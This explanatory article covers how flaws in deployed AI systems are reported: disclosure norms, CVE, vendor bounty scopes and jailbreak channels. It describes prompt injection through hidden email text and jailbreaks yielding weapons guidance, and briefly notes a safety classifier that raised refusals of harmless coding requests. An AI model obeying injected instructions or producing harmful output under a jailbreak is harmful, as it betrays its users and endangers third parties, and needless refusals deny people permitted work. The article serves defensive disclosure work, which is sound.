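# Reporting vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems: disclosure norms, channels, and whether to sign

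## How does coordinated disclosure work, and what is different about flaws in AI systems?

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw tells the party that can fix it before telling anyone else, and the two agree on when to inform the public. Software companies and outside researchers have worked this way for decades. In 2023, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft began to extend the same system to AI, with a form or address for reports, staff who sort them and, in some cases, a cash reward.

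Companies receive many kinds of reports. One person writes about an ordinary bug in a company's website. Another sends a chatbot transcript full of bad medical advice. A third has found text on a web page that can take over an AI agent, a program in which a model acts for its user, for example by reading mail or running code. Each sender must also decide whether to sign with a legal name, use a lasting pseudonym or remain untraceable. That choice affects what the sender risks and perhaps how seriously the company takes the report.

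### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a graduate student uses an AI assistant that summarizes email, and one morning every summary ends with a remark about penguins. The student searches the inbox and finds a newsletter with a line of hidden text telling any AI that reads it to mention penguins. The remarks are harmless, but a stranger has steered the assistant by sending an email, and someone else could use the same method to do harm.

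The usual description of what happens next comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) names five roles. The finder identifies the vulnerability and the reporter tells the vendor about it; the student is both. The vendor is whoever created or maintains the product. A deployer, such as a law firm that had connected the assistant to its lawyers' email, has to install the patch or take some other protective step. A coordinator helps the others work together. Many cases need no coordinator, but Householder and colleagues see reason to bring one in when the reporter lacks experience or time, when the parties disagree, or when a case involves several vendors. The penguin case could easily involve two vendors,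 because the company that sells the assistant may rent the underlying model from another.

The student first confirms the finding by sending a similar email to a test account, recording the date and settings and staying out of other people's mailboxes. The student then reports it through the vendor's published channel, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The vendor validates the report by reproducing the behavior and triages it by ranking it against everything else in the queue. During remediation, the vendor removes the cause or, where it cannot, limits the damage, for instance by making the assistant ask its user before it acts on anything an email contains. Finally, the vendor or the reporter publishes an advisory, which usually carries an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw, and often credits the reporter.

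Customers who run software themselves must each install the patch after publication. The vendor of a hosted assistant changes its own servers, so the fix reaches everyone at once.

These stages don't always happen in this order. Householder and colleagues call disclosure "a process, not an event". The participants keep asking what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it, and the case closes when the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Stages can recur. For example, a model company that receives the penguin report from the assistant's maker will want to validate it again. Stages can also fail separately; an automatic reply, for instance, proves only that the message arrived. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) therefore treats delivery, acknowledgment, acceptance and remediation as four things to measure separately.

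In one well-known AI case, researchers from Google and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data. They followed the coordinated disclosure process closely, telling OpenAI privately and waiting 90 days before they published (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

### Where the rules came from

The US defense research agency funded CERT/CC in 1988 as a standing team to coordinate responses to security incidents, after the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet. Carnegie Mellon University describes it as the world's first computer security incident response team. At first it tended to keep flaws private until the vendor had a patch, and some vendors took the silence as permission to do nothing. Researchers on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which opened in 1993, responded by publishing full details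 immediately, sometimes with working attack code. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued, fairly, that only public embarrassment got bugs fixed and that users had a right to know what they were running. Vendors replied, also fairly, that it armed attackers before anyone had a defense.

Fixed deadlines were the compromise. The reporter keeps quiet for a set period, then publishes whether or not the flaw has been patched, and the vendor knows the date from the start. CERT/CC settled on 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, chose 90 days when it started in 2014. Many researchers now use 90 days too, but it is only a convention. HiddenLayer, a security firm that specializes in AI, gives vendors 60 days under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, with 30 more in special circumstances.

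Two international standards describe how vendors should handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers what it does with a report internally between those two steps. Some vendors also pay for reports. Netscape paid for bugs in its browser as early as 1995, but bug bounties stayed rare until Google and Microsoft adopted them between 2010 and 2013 and platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd began running them for other companies.

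Most people called this process "responsible disclosure" until about 2010, when Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". The older word applied only to the researcher's conduct, so a vendor that had ignored a report for a year could still call the person who finally published it irresponsible. "Coordinated" puts duties on both sides. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software, uses the newer term. HiddenLayer's policy still uses the older one, as does the title of an article by Melissa Hathaway on AI and software flaws, which Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (June 2026) announced.

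Householder and colleagues wrote that vendors new to coordinated disclosure often go through something like the stages of grief, from denial and anger through to acceptance. CERT/CC has kept the remark in its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, a web guide that now also covers AI systems.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

People can't coordinate a fix until they agree that something is wrong, and security people and AI people describe problems in different terms. Householder and colleagues define a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the main public list of vulnerabilities, uses a narrower definition, which Cattell and colleagues quote: a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.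 Much of what worries users of AI damages none of these. For example, a hiring model can mark down applicants from one region without leaking data or crashing.

Some researchers therefore use the broader word "flaw." Cattell and colleagues apply it to any unexpected model behavior that falls outside the intent and scope its makers have defined. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. The definitions give different results when the documentation for a bare model states that it has no protections. Harmful output then falls within the model's stated scope, so it is not a flaw under the definition of Cattell and colleagues. It can still be one under the FLARE-AI definition, because an implicit policy is enough.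 This broader definition suits an outsider better, because a vendor cannot avoid it by disclaiming protections in its documentation.

Like vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents involve flaws, but these two terms come from safety engineering. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard" and distinguish the two mainly by who uses them, security professionals or safety engineers. In practice, the useful distinction is whether someone has to exploit the flaw. An assistant that obeys instructions in incoming mail has a vulnerability, because a sender must choose to abuse it. An assistant that sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarizes a doctor's letter is a hazard, because it can cause harm without an attacker.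 If a patient stops taking a medicine because of such a summary, that is an incident.

### Four kinds of report

Some reports to AI companies are about ordinary software bugs of the kind security teams have handled for thirty years. In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. The bug was in an open-source library that the service used to handle stored data, not in the model. Cattell and colleagues call these "infrastructure reports", a category that also includes flaws in the programming libraries that most machine-learning work depends on.

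The penguin newsletter is an example of prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's interest. How much this matters depends almost entirely on what the system can access. Cattell and colleagues note that a basic chatbot may face little risk, while one with access to a user's email or calendar must have defenses. They read Microsoft's bounty rules in 2024 as excluding prompt injections unless they exposed privileged information belonging to other users.

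In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break the vendor's rules. For example, a quiz app's model may be instructed not to reveal an answer before the player has guessed. If a player asks it to write a short play in which the quizmaster reads the answers aloud, and it does, the vendor's policy has failed, but no third party has attacked anyone. Whether the failure matters depends on what the policy was protecting. Revealing quiz answers does no harm, but giving instructions for making a weapon could. Vendors worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of requests.

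A model can produce a harmful or false output without anyone tricking it. For example, a library's chatbot might tell visitors that the building closes at five when it closes at six. The vendor learns very little from a single error, since every model makes some mistakes, but an error that recurs every Saturday is a problem to fix. Cattell and colleagues separate one-off errors from systematic ones for this reason, using a spam filter as an example. A report that one junk message got through is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed messages may call for no more than fresh training data, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is useful.

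These kinds of flaws overlap. Cattell and colleagues list the extraction of ChatGPT's training data among systematic errors, although someone had to do it deliberately and a security engineer would probably call it an attack. The label matters to the reporter because vendors often have separate inboxes for different kinds, with different rules about what they accept.

### What makes AI flaws harder to report

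**The same input can give different results.** A conventional exploit usually gives the same result each time. Language models generally produce text with some randomness, so a prompt that succeeds once may fail on the next try. If a jailbreak works on a fraction *p* of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1, an engineer who tries the prompt five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing only failures, and needs 29 tries to bring that chance below 5 percent. A report that states how many attempts were made and how many worked is therefore far more useful than a screenshot.

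Statistics pose a greater problem for reports of bias and error. Cattell and colleagues point out that a reporter can choose samples, knowingly or not, that make a sound model look biased, and that a vendor can dismiss a valid complaint by claiming that the system is within its normal error rate. An outsider often cannot tell which has happened.

**Hosted models change without notice.** Most people use commercial models over the internet and cannot see which version they are using. Cattell and colleagues add that outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report, they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, since local law may matter. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website,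 a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

**Fixes are often partial.** A programmer can close a hole in ordinary software by adding a missing check, but a model has no single faulty line to correct. Retraining the model, changing its design or putting a filter in front of it typically makes a behavior rarer without eliminating it. The maker can also narrow what the model is for. Cutting an attack's success rate from ten in a hundred to one is a real improvement, but an attacker who scripts repeated attempts will still get through. *Securing AI*, an early study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists incomplete patches among the ways AI vulnerabilities differ from those in other software. The problem can also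 come back. Cattell and colleagues warn that a fix in one version does not guarantee that the next will be fixed, and they recommend that vendors keep the evidence and retest it at intervals. After talking with AI developers, CERT/CC reports that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean.

**One attack method may work on several vendors' models.** Longpre and colleagues describe "universal flaws" that can affect many general-purpose systems at once. One reason is that many products run on the same few models. But attack prompts developed on one model have also worked on models trained by other companies, so a reporter who has tested a single product may have found a flaw in several. Recipients of AI reports do not pass them on by default, so the reporter has to tell the other vendors.

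These difficulties compound one another, so when a jailbreak stops working, the reporter cannot tell whether the vendor fixed it, the vendor replaced the model for another reason, or that day's attempts failed by chance.

Some of these difficulties are not new. The operator of any web service can change it without telling users, and a single faulty library has exposed hundreds of vendors at a time. CERT/CC began its list of such difficulties in 2014 and 2015 for internet-connected household and industrial devices, and later recognized that many of them also apply to AI systems. Random behavior and the lack of a clean fix have fewer close parallels in older software. They cause the most trouble in the middle of the process, when a vendor has to confirm that a flaw exists and later that it is gone.

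### CVE identifiers and AI

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives publicly known flaws a common identifier, such as CVE-2026-109618 (Rijo, *CVE*, 2026). MITRE has run the list since 1999, and by Rijo's count it has grown from 321 entries to more than 300,000. MITRE authorizes vendors and other bodies to assign identifiers for their own products, and it settles disputes.

Much of a CVE number's value comes from the information others attach to it. A full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database includes a standard name for the affected product, a category for the underlying weakness and a severity score, so a company can automatically check its inventory against the database. This works well for version 4.2 of a program on the company's own server, but badly for a hosted model with no visible version number. Cattell and colleagues observed in 2024 that CVEs for hosted services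 of any kind were rare.

They counted two CVEs that MITRE recognized as machine-learning cases. One, from 2019, was for an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that revealed enough about its scores for an outsider to build a copy of the filter. The other, from 2023, was for a language-model tool that let an attacker run code. Researchers had also found a simple way past the malware detector made by Cylance, but that flaw never received a CVE number, even though CERT/CC published a notice about it.

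Practice has loosened since then, at least for AI flaws with familiar security consequences. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a prompt injection in its 365 Copilot assistant that could expose a user's private data, even though the company had fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. CERT/CC can now issue CVE numbers for AI flaws that several vendors share, as Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at its parent institute, explained in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (July 2026). A jailbreak that yields only forbidden text, or a chatbot that gets closing times wrong, fits the CVE system poorly because it is hard to say whose confidentiality, integrity or availability was compromised.

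The CVE Program is still working out how to handle vulnerabilities in AI systems. Shortly before its spring 2025 conference, a working group was drafting a position on them for the board to review, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. Participants at a meeting on AI in July 2026 found gaps in how the program identifies products and assigns numbers, but the *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record no clear consensus on how far to change it. In September, the board reaffirmed that each independently identifiable vulnerability should have its own number and began changing that "should" to a "must", according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). The rule is sensible for software, but it leaves open whether a prompt that defeats six separately trained models counts as one vulnerability or six.

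Discussions of AI and CVEs are also often about using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. The CVE Program has set conditions for a pilot in which frontier AI researchers assign CVE numbers to what they find, and one condition is that they assign none to issues without real-world security relevance. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) describes a system of AI agents built to classify entries from 2021 to 2025 as adversarial AI, AI supply chain or not AI at all. A raw count of CVEs in AI products would combine all three categories.

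### Two answers from 2024

In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure. Cattell worked with AI Village, a community of hackers interested in AI, and Ghosh and Kaffee with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They were responding to a weakness in the ordinary process. If a software vendor rejects a valid report, the reporter can publish it and others can confirm the flaw by running the exploit, but with an AI model, the vendor may hold the only data that could settle the dispute.

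The proposed process relies on the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. The card would have to state what the system is intended to do, with measurable targets where possible, and its scope, including known problems the vendor does not plan to fix within a year. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise each large customer a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1. A reporter would submit sample inputs, the resulting outputs and an argument that they violate the card. The vendor would first check that the samples show what the reporter claims, then decide whether the behavior violates the card. It could reject the report as out of scope or statistically unsound, or ask for more data. A rejected reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could review the vendor's confidential data without showing it to the reporter.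 Software would automatically verify accepted samples and recheck them later.

Vendors write the model cards themselves, so they could exclude most complaints by keeping the cards vague or narrow. Cattell and colleagues partly anticipated this with a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the vendor didn't list it. They gave no figure for "enough", and they conceded that model cards had no common standard. In *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, an AI Village web page from the same period, Cattell described the scheme as the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning and admitted that it was untested.

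In 2023, CERT/CC's parent institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team to deal with flaws in AI systems that defense and national security organizations use. At the 2024 RSA security conference, McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented the lessons of the team's first months, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* lists. The first is that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They occur throughout a system, in its ordinary code as well as in the model, and the existing processes are mature enough to build on. McIlvenny and Touhill also reported that the complexity of AI systems complicates triage and diagnosis, and that tools for finding AI vulnerabilities were not yet good enough. McIlvenny guessed that at least a fifth of the team's structure would have to change.

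The two positions conflict for some reports, but CERT/CC was discussing security, where the existing process works well enough for a prompt injection that leaks a user's mail. Cattell and colleagues were considering the biased hiring model, which that process does not cover.

Later work drew on each of these. The second Generative Red Team, a public testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, tried out parts of the flaw process on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A workshop that autumn led to a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, with 34 authors from law, security and machine learning. One was a representative of Bugcrowd, which summarizes the paper's demands as standard protections for researchers, better infrastructure for reporting and coordinated disclosure. As of 2026, FLARE-AI provides some of that infrastructure through a shared form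 that can send one report to several recipients, including CERT/CC. It accepts flaws of every kind, as Cattell and colleagues wanted, but it has no equivalent of their independent panel, so whoever receives a report still decides whether it counts.

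## Which channels do AI vendors offer, and which flaws do they accept?

The student who found the penguin newsletter now needs somewhere to report it. Whether a reporting channel exists depends largely on what kind of company made the assistant. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for the reporting rules of 264 companies and read the versions current in August 2025. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36 percent), and only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their rules.

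### How the Edinburgh researchers counted

Piao and colleagues started from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, in nine AI categories, to exclude the many companies that call a product AI for marketing reasons. They merged duplicates and gave each company one category, so a company that trains its own foundation models counts as a model provider even if it also sells a coding assistant. They then looked for a policy in security.txt files (a standard website file that lists where to send security reports), on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and through ordinary search engines. They may have missed a few channels, but they point out that a reporter would probably miss the same ones.

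Of the 264 companies, 40 percent ran a bug bounty and 16 percent an unpaid disclosure program. Another 21 companies gave only an email address or similar contact. Model providers did best, with only 8 percent offering no channel and about half mentioning AI flaws. Among data science and machine-learning platforms, 68 percent had no channel, so someone who finds a flaw in the analytics tool behind a hospital's forecasts, for example, may have nobody to report it to.

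The sample leaves out businesses that put another company's chatbot on their website, like the library with the wrong closing times. A preliminary look by Piao and colleagues suggested such businesses had not yet written rules for AI flaws. So the 36 percent figure is probably too low for AI deployers as a whole.

The study classes 46 vendors as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. "Restrictive" is a harsh label for most of that last group, since 96 of them have no channel for any bug and only seven expressly refuse AI reports. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. The policy of Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention them, yet its maker had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Another 49 silent vendors use a bounty platform whose form offers AI categories, so a reporter can select one without knowing whether the vendor will accept the report.

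Of the 46 proactive vendors, nine describe the AI reports they want, often with examples or testing guides. Another 29 only add AI products or flaw types to their existing lists. The remaining eight do not treat AI problems as security flaws but offer a separate address for reporting them, without a reward.

### Which flaws count

Piao and colleagues counted how many times vendors' policies placed a flaw in or out of scope, and the table below gives their counts. These are safer to use than the percentages in the paper's text, which gives the acceptance rate for hallucinations as 17 percent in one place and 14 percent in another.

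| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are so small that if one vendor changed its policy on jailbreaks, the acceptance rate would move by nine percentage points. They also cover only vendors that mention the flaw, and some mention it only to exclude it.

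Vendors generally accept a flaw most readily when they have described it as a breach of a familiar security goal, and least readily when they have described it by what the model says. The reporter therefore has a reason to start with the effect. "Hidden text in an email can make the assistant forward other messages" will probably be received better than "I found a prompt injection", and much better than "your assistant keeps talking about penguins". The student should first confirm the effect by trying it between two test accounts.

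The scope rules don't match the failures that reach the news well. Piao and colleagues matched the vendors they studied to about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 percent of the incidents, and misinformation made up 15 percent. Few vendors invite reports about either category. The database relies heavily on press coverage, and the press is more likely to cover a chatbot's public mistake than a leak the vendor quietly fixed, so the database probably underrepresents technical failures.

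### Do the vendors' reasons hold up?

Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Lack of demonstrable impact came up eight times, expected model behavior seven, poor reproducibility five and low risk four. Two vendors said a patch was not possible.

Google's version of the impact argument is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is true of the quiz app but not of instructions for a weapon, which endanger people outside the session who may never have used the product. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently see the difference, since both offer five-figure rewards for biological-weapons jailbreaks while excluding ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties. Impact is a good reason for vendors to sort jailbreaks by what they unlock, but not to reject all jailbreak reports.

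Expected behavior is a vaguer reason for rejecting a report. Every language model sometimes makes things up, and the travel company Skyscanner can fairly describe some odd answers as "an acceptable behavior from LLM models". But the vendor decides what counts as expected, so it can use this reason to reject almost any report. Cattell and colleagues wanted measurable targets in model cards largely to prevent that.

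Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Engineers do need to see a failure before fixing it, and OpenAI (2026) has since set a numeric threshold: its public safety bounty accepts a prompt injection against an agent if the attack works at least 50 percent of the time. A stated threshold helps because reporters know what to measure, but 50 percent is a high threshold for an attack that is so easy to repeat. An injection that works one time in ten falls well below it, yet will almost certainly succeed at least once for someone who sends thirty emails.

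Vendors have a better case when they say that they cannot fully fix a model. OpenAI's 2025 rules described model security issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. The same announcement describes an effective partial fix. Amazon researchers had found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded on June 12 with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. A lone reporter is unlikely to get such a fast response, since few have Amazon's name or a government order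 behind them.

The best argument against paying for every jailbreak may be that there are so many, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) don't list this among their main reasons in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. At $50,000 each, a hundred would cost a vendor $5 million for a single model, and the next hundred might be just as easy to find. That is a reason to cap rewards or pay only for new methods, but it doesn't justify having no channel for reports.

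### The large vendors in late 2026

OpenAI has three programs. Its security bounty takes ordinary bugs, and in November 2026 the company raised the top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). The safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, takes AI-specific problems that may not qualify as security flaws. These include prompt injection, agents that take harmful actions, model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning, and ways around account bans. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top payment at $7,500. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports between these two programs, so a report sent to the wrong one can still reach the right team.

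The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its temporary contest for biological jailbreaks into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The penguin finding would not yet qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, even if the assistant were OpenAI's. To qualify, the hidden text must make the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and a remark about penguins does neither. The student would need to show on test accounts that the same method could expose a message and worked at least half the time.

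Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that Google, Meta and xAI all exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their vulnerability programs. Google had a paid program for abuse risks in 2025, but it directs complaints about what a model says to buttons inside the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, a thumbs-down let them label a response as offensive or unsafe, but they received no acknowledgment. A legal form included a question about why the content was unlawful in the user's country and a warning that Google might take no action. The thumbs-down is a sensible way to collect thousands of complaints about single answers, but it is poorly suited to reporting a universal jailbreak because the user has nowhere to explain the method that produced the response.

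xAI, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave call by its newer name, SpaceXAI, tells reporters to send model issues to safety@x.ai. Microsoft is not among the companies whose jailbreak rules they describe, and they cover no Chinese developer. In August 2025 Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI flaws, including inputs crafted to provoke a highly unexpected output. It had also revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the Edinburgh study, mostly the parts about rewards, so its 2025 terms are especially likely to have changed.

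### Four destinations at Anthropic

Anthropic sorts reports into more categories than the other vendors do. Security bugs in its infrastructure and code go to a public, paid bounty on HackerOne, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. On May 7, 2026, the company closed the unpaid disclosure program it also ran there and sent reporters to the bounty. Anthropic's security.txt file, valid to the end of 2026, leads to a form for sending a report directly.

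The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email those to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, with enough detail to replicate the problem. The rules list no reward for these emails, even though the address includes "bugbounty". In February 2025 Anthropic directed the same reports to usersafety@anthropic.com, so reporters should check the date on any copy of the policy they find. The May 2026 rules don't mention prompt injection, so if the penguin assistant were Anthropic's, the student would have to argue that the flaw was in the product's code or permissions and not just in the model's responses.

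Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. People apply to join the program, according to a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Those Anthropic admits sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic alone decides how much an answer reveals.

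Since mid-2026, a dedicated HackerOne program has accepted jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic still linked to the program on November 22, 2026.

The scope of Anthropic's bounties has narrowed over time. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an invitation-only program that accepted both cyber jailbreaks and those involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later announced a contest limited to CBRN, with a top reward of $25,000. The current paid program's questions concern only biology.

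Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and closed about biological ones. The timing supports this, because Anthropic announced the cyber program on the day the government lifted its export controls. But the company was already paying for cyber jailbreaks in 2024, well before that dispute, and it may have other reasons for the difference. A biological report can contain dangerous instructions, while much of what a cyber jailbreak produces is also useful to defenders. A jailbreak that works in both fields now belongs in two programs with nearly opposite rules on secrecy.

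The table shows six vendors' terms, with the date of the version or description used for each. A dash marks a term missing from the source.

| Channel | Flaws accepted | Open to | Payment | Promised response | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security bugs | Public | Up to nearly $172,000 | – | Ticong, Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, on Bugcrowd | Prompt injection and other agent risks, proprietary information, account integrity; no jailbreaks | Public | Up to $7,500 | – | OpenAI, Mar 2026; Briefly for the amount |
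| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal biological jailbreaks | By application | $50,000 | – | OpenAI, Jul 2026 |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty, on HackerOne | Security bugs | Public, except people under US sanctions | Yes | Acknowledgment in 3 business days | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| modelbugbounty@anthropic.com | Jailbreaks and other safety issues | Anyone | – | – | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty, on HackerOne | Universal biological jailbreaks | By application | Up to $35,000 | – | Anthropic, May 2026 |
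| Anthropic web form | Universal biological jailbreaks | No application mentioned | – | – | Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Aug 2026 |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program, on HackerOne | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | – | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Aug 2026 |
| Google vulnerability programs | Security flaws, model extraction; no jailbreaks | – | Yes | – | Piao and colleagues, Aug 2025; Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Aug 2026 |
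| Google in-product buttons and legal form | Harmful or unlawful responses | Any user | – | None | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Aug 2026 |
| Microsoft bug bounty | AI flaws listed in its severity table | – | Yes, by severity | – | Piao and colleagues, Aug 2025 |
| Meta bug bounty | Security flaws; no jailbreaks or content issues | – | Yes | – | Piao and colleagues, Aug 2025; Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Aug 2026 |
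| xAI bug bounty | Security flaws; no model issues | – | Yes | – | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Aug 2026 |
| safety@x.ai | Model issues | Anyone | – | – | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Aug 2026 |

### Is there a safe route for the most dangerous jailbreaks?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find a CBRN jailbreak have nowhere safe to send it if a bounty program has rejected them or they won't sign a non-disclosure agreement. Posting it on social media would let anyone use it before the vendor could respond. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, has found such jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers.

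Anthropic's help pages contradict part of this. On January 31, 2026, *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats, and mentioned no application, non-disclosure agreement or payment. Anthropic still listed the form on August 7, four days after Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their essay, which does not discuss the form.

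The claim is therefore too strong for a biological jailbreak of Claude, but it is more accurate for other cases. The form's description covers only biological threats, so a chemical-weapons jailbreak would have to go to Anthropic's general address for safety issues. OpenAI's program for biological jailbreaks requires an application, and Google's buttons provide no place to describe a method.

Anthropic has a form for submitting reports, but the help page does not promise a reply or protection for the sender. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that testing for harmful output can itself break a vendor's usage rules, and that a safe harbor written for security research may not cover it. They add that vendors often provide no clear way to report a jailbreak to the right team, and that they themselves have had to contact people they knew at those companies.

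Barton-Cooper had no such contact at xAI when he emailed safety@x.ai in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. This is his own account, and the essay gives no response from xAI. The company may have read the email and blocked the method without telling him, but he had no way to know.

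He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. Legal scholars have raised that worry about AI developers in general. Nothing in the xAI case shows that this fear caused the silence, and outsiders would see the same silence if the inbox were understaffed.

A vendor can also reply at first and then stop answering. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article from December, retells the complaint of a security researcher who had worked with colleagues at CERT/CC's parent institute. Claude was vulnerable to two of the seven jailbreaks they found, and Anthropic marked both "resolved" after the researcher reported them. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher retested one of them and found that the same prompts still worked. By the researcher's account,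 Anthropic did not answer the follow-up reports.

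## Who passes a report on when several vendors share the flaw?

A vendor can answer a report promptly and still leave most of the people at risk exposed, because other companies' products may have the same flaw. This happens easily with AI agents because one company trains the model, another builds a product around it, and a third may supply the code that lets the product read a mailbox.

### One newsletter, six parties to tell

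An invented extension of the penguin case shows how responsibility divides. The student sends the newsletter to test accounts on two more agents, a travel planner and a help-desk tool, and both start mentioning penguins. The email assistant and the travel planner run on one company's model, and the help-desk tool runs on another's. All three fetch mail through the same connector, a small open-source program that passes the text of each message to the model. The connector includes text that a human reader can't see and doesn't mark any of the text as coming from a stranger.

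Everyone involved could do something about this, and everyone has a respectable reason to think someone else should.

| Party | What it could change | Why it might call the flaw someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer of the connector | Remove invisible text and label the rest as untrusted | The connector delivers what the message contains, and a model shouldn't obey it |
| Two model developers | Train the models to ignore instructions in fetched material | The product makers chose to give the model strangers' mail and the power to act on it |
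| Three product makers | Limit what the agent can do, or make it ask the user first | They use the model and the connector as supplied |

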